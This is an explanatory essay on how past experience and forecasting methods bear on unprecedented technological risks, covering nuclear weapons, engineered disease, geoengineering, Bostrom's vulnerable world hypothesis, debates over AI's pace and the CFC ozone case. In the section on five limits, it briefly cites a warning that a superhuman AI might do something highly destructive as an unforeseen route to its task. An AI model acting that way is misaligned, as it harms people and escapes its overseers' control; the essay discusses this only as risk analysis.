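# Unprecedented technologies and catastrophic risk: what past experience and foresight methods can and cannot show

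## What makes a technological risk unprecedented

An unprecedented technological risk is the possibility that a new technology will cause harm of a size or kind that no earlier technology has caused. People usually judge a hazard by how often it has occurred before, which helps little with something that has never happened. Current concern centres on engineered diseases, deliberate alteration of the climate and advanced artificial intelligence, but the standard example is nuclear weapons. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a short policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, begins with them. It estimates that the first atomic bomb was a thousand times as destructive as other weapons, and that hydrogen bombs were a thousand times more destructive again. The United States bombed Hiroshima only six years after Albert Einstein sent his warning letter to President Roosevelt.

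Those figures are rounded but roughly correct. President Truman announced in August 1945 that the Hiroshima bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT and over two thousand times the blast of the British "Grand Slam", until then the largest bomb used in war (his statement is reproduced by the National Constitution Center). His figure for the yield was too high, and physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, knew this at the time, according to Physics Today's *Hiroshima bomb's explosive yield less than reported*. The number may have come from the earlier Trinity test of a different type of bomb. In *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions*, J. Malik of Los Alamos later estimated 15,000 tons (15 kilotons) for Hiroshima, give or take 20 per cent, and 21 kilotons for Nagasaki. At 15 kilotons, Truman's ratio falls to about fifteen hundred. The second jump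 began with the first American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, which yielded 10.4 million tons (megatons) according to Smithsonian Magazine, nearly 700 times Hiroshima. It reached the full thousandfold in 1954 with a 15-megaton test in the Marshall Islands, the subject of Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014).

The break with the past is even sharper when explosives are compared by their power per unit of weight. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but the best was 4,500 times as potent by 1945 and five million times by 1960. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits an exponential curve to explosives from gunpowder onwards and estimates that progress at that pace would have taken about seven thousand years to reach the Nagasaki bomb. A straight line, or a curve that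 leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than three thousand years. The paper attributes the jump to the large difference between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei.

On other measures there was hardly a jump. AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost roughly $10,500 a ton, while the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 if the cost of developing the bomb is spread over the first nine weapons. (The evidence is weak, and the TNT price covers only the material.) The death toll of a single raid did not jump either. *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014) compares the atomic bombing with the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, in which more than 330 bombers killed roughly 100,000 people. The Hiroshima bomb killed between 90,000 and 160,000. Wellerstein warns against treating the two as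 equivalent, since the atomic bomb killed at least a quarter of a small city and the fires killed at most 2 per cent of a huge one. But when he modelled the Hiroshima bomb falling on Tokyo, using a population map, it killed two to four times as many people as the fire raid, far short of a thousand times as many. The biggest change was that one aircraft could now cause destruction that had previously taken hundreds. So a claim that a technology is unprecedented needs to specify the quantity being measured, and explosive power is a poor proxy for deaths.

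In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that four months of laboratory work had made a nuclear chain reaction in uranium probable, and that bombs of a new type were "conceivable—though much less certain". He had no past nuclear explosions to count, so he reasoned from physics. He correctly expected that a single bomb could destroy a whole port, but he imagined it arriving by boat and thought such bombs might well be too heavy for aircraft, whereas an aircraft dropped one six years and four days later.

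### The scales of harm

Writers on these risks use "catastrophic" for anything from the deaths of a few per cent of humanity to human extinction, so it helps to distinguish four scales.

| Scale | Meaning | Nearest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Regional disaster | Mass death or ruin in one part of the world | The Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's people |
| Global catastrophe | Serious damage to human well-being across the world | The 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population |
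| Collapse of civilisation | Loss of central government, infrastructure and advanced technology across most of the world | None; the fall of Rome was a regional collapse |
| Extinction | The death of every human being | None |

The scales sort events by reach as well as by toll. This is why the Black Death is in the first row, even though it killed a larger share of the world's population (about a tenth) than the 1918 influenza did. In its broad sense, "global catastrophe" also includes the two rows below it. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a collapse counts as existential only if people never recover from it.

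Reading "catastrophic" as "extinction" therefore greatly exaggerates a claim. In 2014 the world held some seven billion people. An event that killed one billion of them would have been the deadliest in history, and it would have left six billion alive. The Future of Humanity Institute brief distinguishes between the two. It refers to hundreds of millions or billions of deaths from new technologies in general, and singles out synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological systems) and human-level AI as threats to the survival of the species. It also cites a 2008 Oxford conference whose participants put the chance of a technological global catastrophe within a century above ten per cent, but that figure is not the chance of extinction. The brief's own cost estimate assumes that such a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of civilisation. The evidence also differs between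 scales. Past wars and epidemics bear directly on the first two rows of the table, but there are no cases among humans for the last row.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord were among the researchers who wrote the brief, which appeared in September 2014. The group worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Project and a programme on future technology in Oxford, and at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The brief discusses four technologies: synthetic biology, AI, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the Earth's climate) and distributed manufacturing (production without central factories, of which 3D printing is an early form).

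Two of the seven, Beckstead and Ord (2014), also wrote a companion chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, for the evidence volume of the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report. The volume carries a notice that its contents are not government policy. The chapter covers only existential risks, leaves out distributed manufacturing, and discusses the benefits of technology at greater length. Over 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled to about 80, and Beckstead and Ord point out that these gains are net of all the accidents and side effects. They therefore think the record supports innovation as far as ordinary technological risks are concerned, but they worry that the most important risks may not yet have shown up in it.

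### Reading a record of floods

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from hazards with plenty of data, and river flooding is an easy example to learn it from. Suppose a town has recorded its river's highest level each year for a century and wants to know how high to build its flood wall.

The river rose above four metres in five of the hundred years. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred among past cases judged similar, is therefore 5 per cent a year. But if farmers drained the marshes upstream forty years ago, and four of the five floods came after that, the earlier years are no longer similar enough. The last forty years are the better guide, and they give 10 per cent a year, twice the first estimate. The set of cases chosen as similar enough is called the reference class. The flood record alone is not enough to choose the right class; someone also has to know about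 the marshes.

If a town's highest recorded flood reached five metres, an engineer can estimate the chance of a seven-metre flood by fitting a curve to the recorded heights and extending it beyond them. This is extrapolation, the use of a pattern from observed conditions to predict what happens outside them. It can work well if the record is representative and the river keeps behaving as it has. The seven-metre flood is a tail risk, meaning an outcome at the far, thin end of the distribution. On some rivers the tail is heavy, which means that extreme floods are rare but still common enough to account for most of the total damage. One seven-metre flood may then do more damage than all the century's smaller floods combined, so the town's average yearly loss depends mostly on an event that is missing from its records.

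Suppose that a power company then builds a dam upstream. If the dam burst, it could cause a flood far higher than seven metres. A hundred years of records of rain-fed floods give no evidence of how likely that is, because a dam burst is a new cause of flooding rather than a more extreme case of the old one. Fitting a better curve to the old heights would not help.

Explosives before and after 1945 differ in the same way, and at least one expert made the mistake that is easy to make with the dam. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to both Roosevelt and Truman, had discounted the atomic bomb because he judged it by conventional explosives, which he knew extremely well but which were the wrong reference class. In a recollection that appears in Kennesaw State University's *Testimony of Akira Onogi*, he attributed the error to his "long experience with explosives in the Navy".

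### Frequency and credence

The town's 5 per cent is a frequency, the number of floods divided by the number of years. Many probabilities in this field are not based on counts. President Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". He had no set of similar crises to count, so his estimate was a credence, a probability understood as a degree of belief.

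Credences follow the same arithmetic as frequencies, and people often use them sensibly, as a doctor does with a patient who fits no textbook case. The two differ in how they can be tested. Another century of measurements will test the town's 5 per cent, but the crisis can't be repeated to test Kennedy's estimate, and its peaceful end is compatible with odds of one in three, one in two or one in a thousand. Beckstead and Ord make this point about a survey in which AI researchers gave probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI and for its effects. They write that such numbers represent "personal degrees of confidence" rather than a precise estimate of an objective chance. In practice, the danger is that readers will confuse the two, because "ten per cent" looks the same whether it came from a flood gauge or a poll at a conference.

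### Two claims about the limits of experience

The Future of Humanity Institute brief lists distinctive features of unprecedented risks, two of which concern the use of past experience. The first is that "we cannot use historical frequencies to gauge their probability of occurring", so judgement must include some speculation. The second is that nobody can count on learning to handle these risks through experience or trial and error.

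Engineered disease illustrates the reasoning behind the first claim. Natural selection limits natural pathogens, because a germ that spreads too easily and kills too reliably runs out of hosts. A laboratory could in principle combine high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period, which Beckstead and Ord say occur only separately in nature. The record of natural epidemics would then be roughly as useful for predicting an engineered one as the record of rain-fed floods is for predicting the burst dam. The brief gives this reasoning a single sentence, which is too little to establish how far it holds or to address its critics. The claim rules out only one way of arriving at a probability. Beckstead and Ord go on to use Kennedy's odds and the Oxford conference's ten per cent, which are credences, and they also rely on the historical record where they think it applies, namely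 for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

The second claim, about managing a risk, depends heavily on the scale of harm. In nuclear testing, people did learn from an error. According to Brookings, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo device expected a yield of five or six megatons but got fifteen, because they had not understood how much the lithium compound in the fuel would add to the blast. Fallout exposed an estimated 665 inhabitants of the Marshall Islands to excessive radiation and killed a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat some 80 miles away. Concern about such fallout did much to bring about the 1963 treaty that moved tests underground. The islanders suffered terribly, but people could still learn from the error because humanity survived it.

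That sequence of error, harm and correction requires survivors, and it works best when the first trial can be small. Beckstead and Ord therefore limit the claim to the highest stakes and allow that people can manage lesser risks by trial and error. Geoengineering is hard to place in either category. In a case study printed with the chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge note that the technology is meant to act on the whole planet, so that choosing it puts "all our eggs in one basket". Such an experiment has no control group. Ending it could also be the most dangerous step, because if a country sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere for years and then suddenly stopped, the planet might warm abruptly and severely.

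In place of frequencies, people who judge such risks turn to other kinds of evidence:

- the history of earlier technologies, both the harms nobody foresaw and the alarms that proved false
- the length of time for which humanity has already survived
- statistics on the sizes of past wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks
- calculations from physical theory, or from a chain of steps that would have to occur
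- the credences of experts and of forecasters with a measured record
- trend lines in what a technology can do, and tests of the technology itself
- scenarios, exercises and horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later

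## The argument that past safety does not bound future harm

The history of earlier technologies is reassuring on its face. Almost every major invention has brought accidents and side effects, and Beckstead and Ord judge that these risks have been small beside the benefits. Someone with only this record to go on would expect the next technology to follow the pattern. Several writers supply parts of an argument against that expectation, and in order the parts are:

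1. Past technologies did their harm within certain limits, such as the short reach of most accidents or the scarcity of a key material.
2. Some new technologies remove one or more of those limits.
3. A record that comes from inside the limits is weak evidence about what happens beyond them.
4. The good record is therefore weak evidence that harm from these new technologies will stay within its past range.

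The argument removes a reason for confidence without giving any probability of disaster, so anyone who claims that disaster is likely needs further evidence. Similarly, an engineer who points out that nobody has tested a bridge above forty tonnes is not predicting that it will fall at forty-one. The argument also depends largely on the claim that particular technologies remove particular limits, which people have to check case by case.

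### Five limits

Natural selection only loosely limits the harm a disease does. By Beckstead and Ord's figures, smallpox killed more than 300 million people in the first half of the twentieth century. In 2001 Australian researchers accidentally produced a form of mousepox, a disease that does not normally kill mice, with a fatality rate of 60 per cent, even among mice that were immune to the original. This is good evidence that human intervention can make a virus far deadlier than its natural form, and can do so by mistake. But it is evidence only about lethality in one animal, while the fear about engineered pathogens is of a human disease that combines high lethality, easy spread and slow onset. Natural selection would also continue to act on an engineered germ after its release and might make it milder, though perhaps only after it had killed a great many people.

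Most technologies cause local damage, so unaffected places can send help and serve as a comparison. Geoengineering is meant to affect the whole planet, so there is little doubt that it would remove this limit. The Future of Humanity Institute brief lists drought, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer among the possible effects of spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere, and describes the means of doing so as already within reach. A single country could make the decision for everyone, and the case study in Beckstead and Ord's chapter adds that even a wealthy individual might. But greenhouse gases from ordinary industry already alter the climate of the whole planet, so past harm has not been quite as local as the argument requires. The case study also notes that people can refrain from geoengineering, at least for now, whereas commercial rewards encourage the development of other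 risky technologies.

Scarce materials have helped to keep nuclear weapons in few hands. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and governments can guard both. The brief's concern about distributed manufacturing is that small machines in homes could one day make a very wide range of products, including weapons, without a factory that an inspector could visit. People have already made working firearms with 3D printers. As a nuclear danger, this is the weakest of the cases, because a machine that shapes parts does not supply fissile material. Scarcity would stop limiting access only if such machines also made enrichment easy, or if they could build some other weapon of similar power from common materials. The brief's most extreme version, a home fabricator that assembles products atom by atom, remains hypothetical.

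People have so far set the pace of technology because they have to design, approve and operate each new machine, and they can usually switch it off. Artificial intelligence might end this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper illustrates this by replaying the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The danger is that human thought and the timetables of institutions would not speed up along with the technology. If they did,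 events would unfold as before, only sooner.

Loss of control is a separate danger from the speed of change. The Future of Humanity Institute brief warns that an AI system with more than human ability might do something highly destructive because it happened to lie on an unforeseen route to completing its task. Neither danger has a past case at the relevant scale. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade is also an extrapolation. It relies on the paper's estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, and it assumes that this growth will continue after AI catches up. Doubts about extrapolating from the past record are therefore some reason to doubt this forecast too.

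People can lose the chance to learn from failure even without any new science, if the smallest realistic failure is already too large. Nuclear war is the clearest case, and an old one. Bomb designers could correct their theory after the Castle Bravo test, but nobody can hold a trial nuclear war. Decades without a nuclear war support the belief that each side's power to retaliate deters the other, but nobody has experienced what would follow if deterrence failed. Engineered diseases, geoengineering and advanced AI could pose the same problem, since people learn most easily from faults that stay local and unfold slowly.

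### Why a good fit fails outside its range

A small example shows why even a long safety record from within the limits of past experience may not bound the harm beyond them. Let x be the scale on which people use a technology, and D the damage it does. One scientist proposes D = x, so that ten times the use does ten times the damage. Another proposes D = x + (x/100)⁴, which adds a second process whose damage grows with the fourth power of the scale.

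| Scale of use, x | Damage if D = x | Damage if D = x + (x/100)⁴ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.0001 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 100 | 101 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | elevenfold |

Suppose that nobody has yet used the technology at a scale above 10, and that each measurement of the damage is off by about 5 per cent. Averaging n measurements divides the error by only √n, so it would take about 25 million measurements at x = 10 to bring the error down to the size of the difference between the two formulas. Any sensible statistician would choose D = x, which is simpler and fits the data very well. If the second formula is true, that choice understates the damage at x = 1,000 by a factor of eleven.

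The dangerous term was always present but too small to notice. It adds 1 per cent to the damage at a scale of x = 100 and doubles it at about x = 464. More years of careful records at x = 10 would make the scientists more confident without improving their knowledge of the damage at x = 1,000.

Another formula could match the same records but level off beyond the tested range, perhaps because people take shelter or because little is left to damage. The records alone are not enough to tell whether that formula or the alarming one is right. That would require some knowledge of what causes the damage, or a cautious test at a larger scale. Besides raising x, a technology that removes a limit may also add a cause of harm that the old formula lacks, as the dam did in the river example.

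### The urn of inventions

The best-known image for this argument comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to care or wisdom.

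He supports this with a counterfactual about nuclear history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one.

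Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret, and if he had said nothing, others would have found it. A government might have closed the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and physicists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. After the first explosions, the government might have confiscated glass and batteries, but not all of them. Bostrom expects that, of the millions of people then able to destroy a city, hundreds would have done it out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

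The physics of uranium, which nobody chose, prevented this. Given how little anyone knew in 1933, the story is a good reason to think humanity was lucky with nuclear weapons. But it does not show that the urn contains a black ball. If no technology of that kind is possible, the long run of safe draws needed no luck.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, there is no dependable way to settle global problems that touch vital national interests, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy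 civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A 15 per cent death toll would be well above the share of humanity that the 1918 influenza killed, but far from extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

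Cheap weapons are only one of the ways in which he thinks the world could be vulnerable. He distinguishes four:

- Destruction becomes easy, so that a few malicious people are enough, as in the story of the battery and the glass.
- Powerful states gain a strong reason to strike first. This might have happened in the Cold War if missile submarines had been easy to track, because neither side could then have counted on being able to retaliate.
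- A great many people each do slight damage that adds up to ruin. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that emissions would have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
- A technology has a hidden danger that its users discover too late. His example is a physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter", which existing analysis gives a negligible chance.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the chance of drawing a black ball from the urn after a run of draws without one, for someone who at the start considers every proportion of black balls equally likely. After n safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). After a thousand safe inventions, the chance that the next one is ruinous is therefore 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one ruinous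 invention among the next thousand is 1,000/2,001, or about 50 per cent.

The larger figure comes from multiplying the chances of safety at each step, from 1,001/1,002 and 1,002/1,003 up to 2,000/2,001. The product simplifies to 1,001/2,001. The result barely depends on how finely one counts inventions. If historians listed a million of them, the chance of harm from the next one would fall to about one in a million, but the chance over the next million would still be about half. Under this rule, a safe record justifies confidence about the next invention but very little confidence about a future with as many inventions as the past.

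The 50 per cent figure deserves little trust as a forecast. Laplace's starting assumption is pessimistic, since it gives even odds of ruin on the first draw, and it gives no weight to the possibility that there are no black balls. Suppose someone starts with even odds that there are none, and uses Laplace's assumption if there are some. After a thousand safe draws, the chance of a black ball in the next thousand is then about 0.05 per cent, about a thousandth of the earlier figure. Both calculations use the same safe draws, so the difference comes entirely from the starting assumptions.

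Both of Laplace's figures also assume that future draws resemble past ones, which is false if the argument about limits is right. The figures are too low if inventors reach more dangerous parts of the urn as they go, and too high if people have learned to recognise danger in advance. Bostrom himself makes the image more realistic by adding textures that may hint at a ball's colour, strings that may tie some balls together so that one drags out others, and a throng of "scuffling prospectors" in place of a single careful hand. Textures matter most for the calculation, because researchers who can feel that a ball is suspicious may leave it alone, and then the draws are no longer random.

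### Everything is new in some respect

Critics can object that the argument applies to too many technologies. The first railways also removed a limit, since they carried passengers faster than any horse. A Victorian could have used the same four steps to dismiss the record of coaches and canals as evidence about railways. If every technology is unprecedented in some way, being unprecedented does not distinguish the dangerous ones.

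The reference class problem underlies this. Any case belongs to many classes, which can give very different base rates. Suppose we use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that a new method of cooling the planet proves ruinous. The estimate is 1 in 1,002 if we count the method as one more invention after a thousand safe ones. It is 1 in 3 if we count it as the second technology able to devastate the world, after nuclear weapons, which have not yet done so. It is 1 in 2 if we count it as the first deliberate attempt to set the Earth's temperature, since that class has no past cases. None of these numbers deserves belief. They all draw on the same history and differ only because of the class chosen.

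The drained marshes in the river example suggest a partial reply. A class is better the more its members share the causes that matter, so some novelties matter more than others. The Victorians could learn something about trains from coaches, because a derailment, like an overturned coach, mostly harms the people on board and nearby, however fast the train is going. We can learn much less from coaches about particles in the upper atmosphere, which nothing confines to one place.

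Given this reply, anyone who calls a technology unprecedented has to name the limit that kept past harm down, explain how it did so, and give evidence that the technology removes it. The mousepox result is such evidence, but the mere possibility of atom-by-atom factories is not. Without such evidence, the past safety record is still some evidence about future harm. Warnings about a new technology can also be compared with past warnings, some of which proved false.

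### Whether societies adapt in time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest case for continuity with the past. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, since both transformed societies, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow spread of those products through society. They expect benefits and risks to come mainly with use, so on their view even a sudden advance in the laboratory would affect the world gradually.

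Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns how slowly organisations change. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed in productivity figures, because the gains came only when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic illustrates the reason for caution. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used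 generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

They expect institutions to respond when something goes wrong. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, share prices plunged, probably in part because of automated trading, and new curbs followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Their view directly challenges the claim that AI removes the limit of human speed. They think the limit lies mostly in hospitals, firms and regulators, and that faster machines do not remove it.

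*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against "the false comfort of prediction" and recommends resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and respond to them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) develops the point. It argues that attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. It adds that governments that fail to invest in resilience may eventually have to take harsher and less effective measures.

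The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. But even a reader who accepts the evidence of slow adoption may doubt that it applies to catastrophes. The evidence describes typical users, such as hospitals, which adopt technology slowly because they are careful. A terrorist group does not wait for a regulator's approval, and a single reckless user is enough to cause some kinds of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this difference. Their argument about jobs relies on slow diffusion, but they address misuse with a separate argument about resilience.

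Resilience works best when the first failure is survivable. Stock markets adopted circuit breakers after the crash, which the economy had survived. Some AI researchers similarly expect AI systems to fail in small ways long before they could fail in ways that threaten extinction. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it might fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. This supports preparation but gives no reason to think that the small failures will not come first. The underlying factual disagreement is over whether a dangerous system would first fail mildly and leave enough time to respond. *AI as Normal Technology* treats decades as the usual timescale. If *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is right about the pace of AI progress, trial and error over decades would be too slow.

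### Technology that lowers risk

New technology can also restore a limit or create a new one. Vaccines and early detection slow the spread of a disease whether it comes from nature or a laboratory. After an engineered mousepox was created, researchers found therapies that protected mice from it. A society that stopped inventing would still face its existing dangers, such as nuclear weapons and natural epidemics, and would give up inventions that could reduce them.

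Some balls in the urn are antidotes to others. If a black ball has one antidote and the balls come out in random order, the black ball comes out first half the time. If it has three antidotes, any one of which is enough, it comes out before all of them only a quarter of the time. Faster invention might even help by shortening the wait between a danger and its antidote.

But real inventions do not arrive in random order. Scientists usually develop a vaccine after they have met the disease, and it protects nobody until it has been produced and injected. Bostrom proposes influencing the order through what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He concedes that this policy cannot help where destruction stays permanently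 easier than defence, and he suspects that nuclear weapons may be such a case. The objection therefore works well against a general suspicion of new technology, but it works against a warning about a particular technology only if someone can name the antidote and say when it will be ready.

### Surveillance as a remedy

The most controversial part of Bostrom's paper is about what would make a vulnerable world safe. Where individuals can cause mass destruction, he thinks the only general protection is policing that stops nearly every attempt in advance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI systems would check the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to human officers. Where the danger comes from states, he thinks the world would need a global authority strong enough to overrule them.

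He also argues against waiting until the danger is plain. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament, and the warning time for a biological discovery might be days. He raises the possibility of building the surveillance system early and leaving most of it switched off, though he admits that its mere existence could make oppression more likely.

Critics fear that the image of the urn makes almost any degree of control look reasonable, since a black ball would be worse than any loss of liberty. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns of the harms of relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom lists many such harms himself. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and pressure people to conform, and a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never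 permit an alternative. He says his paper gives one reason for stronger control, whose weight depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and does not judge whether stronger control would be better on balance.

That is a fair defence of the paper, and an unwelcome remedy is no evidence about what the urn contains. But the argument about limits applies to the remedy as well. Past governments also abused their power within limits, because they had rival states, their subjects could sometimes flee, and no police force had the means to watch everyone at once. A worldwide surveillance state would remove these limits, so the record of better-behaved past governments would be weak evidence that it was safe.

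## Past technologies: harms nobody foresaw and warnings that proved wrong

Manufacturers have sold products as safe that later did worldwide damage, and scientists have warned of dangers that never appeared. The best-documented case of unforeseen harm is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used coolants that were poisonous and could catch fire, according to an article in the magazine The Mindful Word. In the late 1920s Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, looked for a replacement and chose compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 he inhaled one of them in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. The gases reacted with almost nothing, and industry soon found many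 other uses for them.

For four decades hardly anyone asked where the gases went. Most people thought of air pollution as a regional problem of cities, according to Times Higher Education's *Emission to kill*. In 1971 James Lovelock, an independent scientist who had built an extremely sensitive detector, found the gas CFC-11 in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. The atmosphere held roughly as much CFC-11 as industry had ever made.

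In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Sherwood Rowland of the University of California describes how he took this up as a puzzle about the fate of a molecule. He worked on radioactivity, and his sponsor, the US Atomic Energy Commission, let him look into the matter if he paid for it from money already set aside for that work. He and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, went through the ways in which the lower atmosphere gets rid of gases. Some gases absorb visible light and fall apart, some dissolve in rain, and almost all those with carbon-hydrogen bonds oxidise. CFC-11 does none of these things. It drifts for decades until chance carries it to a height of 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light splits it and frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

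Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. The two chemists published their result in *Nature* in 1974. It concerned the whole planet because ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light.

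Much of Molina and Rowland's calculation held up well. In air samples collected by balloon in 1975, the amount of CFC-11 at each height matched their prediction. They had also calculated that an average molecule of CFC-11 would last 40 to 75 years, and by 1995 the best estimate from measurements was 50 years. Governments nevertheless did little. In the late 1970s only the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs, and only in spray cans.

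In May 1985, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was collapsing every spring. The October average had been 300 to 320 Dobson units (the standard measure) in the 1960s and was below 200 in 1984. The Nobel Prize press release describes the loss as far greater, at least at times, than earlier calculations of the CFC effect suggested. The two-step cycle could not explain it, because the second step needs free oxygen atoms and the lower polar stratosphere has very few. Chemists later worked out that clouds form there in the extreme winter cold, and that reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight breaks up in spring. The chlorine can then destroy ozone without any free oxygen atoms.

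Aircraft flights in 1987 provided the strongest evidence. On 23 August, a few days after the sun returned, the air over Antarctica contained high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO), but the ozone was still intact. By 16 September about two thirds of the ozone had gone, and its levels were low wherever ClO was high. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause, but the worst damage happened in a place and through a process that their theory did not include.

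In 1985, existing statistical analyses showed no significant ozone loss in the northern hemisphere. Rowland and Neil Harris then analysed the long record from Arosa in Switzerland separately for each calendar month, and found that ozone had declined in several autumn and winter months since 1970. A larger panel confirmed winter losses at all 18 northern stations whose records were long enough.

In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to January 1996. CFC-11 levels in the air had stopped rising by 1995, but recovery takes far longer than the ban did. CFC-12 has an average lifetime of 102 years, so about 59 per cent (e^(−54/102)) of whatever escaped at the start of 1996 will still be in the air in 2050.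 Rowland expected large Antarctic ozone losses to continue until at least the middle of the twenty-first century.

### How much was luck

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 prize with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his Nobel lecture that humanity had been "extremely lucky" to avoid much worse ozone loss. Atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine. If the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he argued, the world would have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem.

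The chemistry behind Crutzen's counterfactual is sound. Rowland also describes the bromine reactions as exceedingly efficient, and industry made long-lived bromine gases, the halons, for fire extinguishers. It is less clear that bromine compounds could have replaced CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, since bromine is scarcer and heavier than chlorine and many of its compounds break down before they reach the stratosphere. Still, the counterfactual is less speculative than Bostrom's story of a nuclear bomb made from a battery and some glass, because the dangerous substances exist.

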